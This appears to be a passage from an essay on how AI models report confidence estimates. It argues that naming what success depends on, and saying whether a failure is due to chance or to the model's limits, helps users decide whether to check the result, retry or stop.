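When the stakes are equal, an estimate of 50% doesn't help much in deciding whether to accept a task, since accepting and declining are worth about the same. It is more useful as a reason to check the result. The model can make checking easier by naming what success depends on. In Kaddour and colleagues' dark-mode example, the model wrote before starting that its main risk was getting the exact name of a setting wrong. A user could have looked up that name in a minute, but the later estimate of 82% gave them nothing to check.

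Users would also benefit from knowing why the estimate is 50%. If the task is variable, with an even chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 88%, so a user who can reliably check the answer should try again after a failure. If the task is opaque, and the model will either always solve it or always fail, further attempts won't change the result. A statement such as "I might get this right on another try" or "I can't tell whether I'm able to do this" is therefore more informative than the number alone.

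A model may not know whether a task is borderline or beyond its ability, but repeated attempts can help show which. A model with even odds of success on each attempt would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time. After four confirmed failures, the user has good reason to stop and try a stronger model, add information or do the task themselves.
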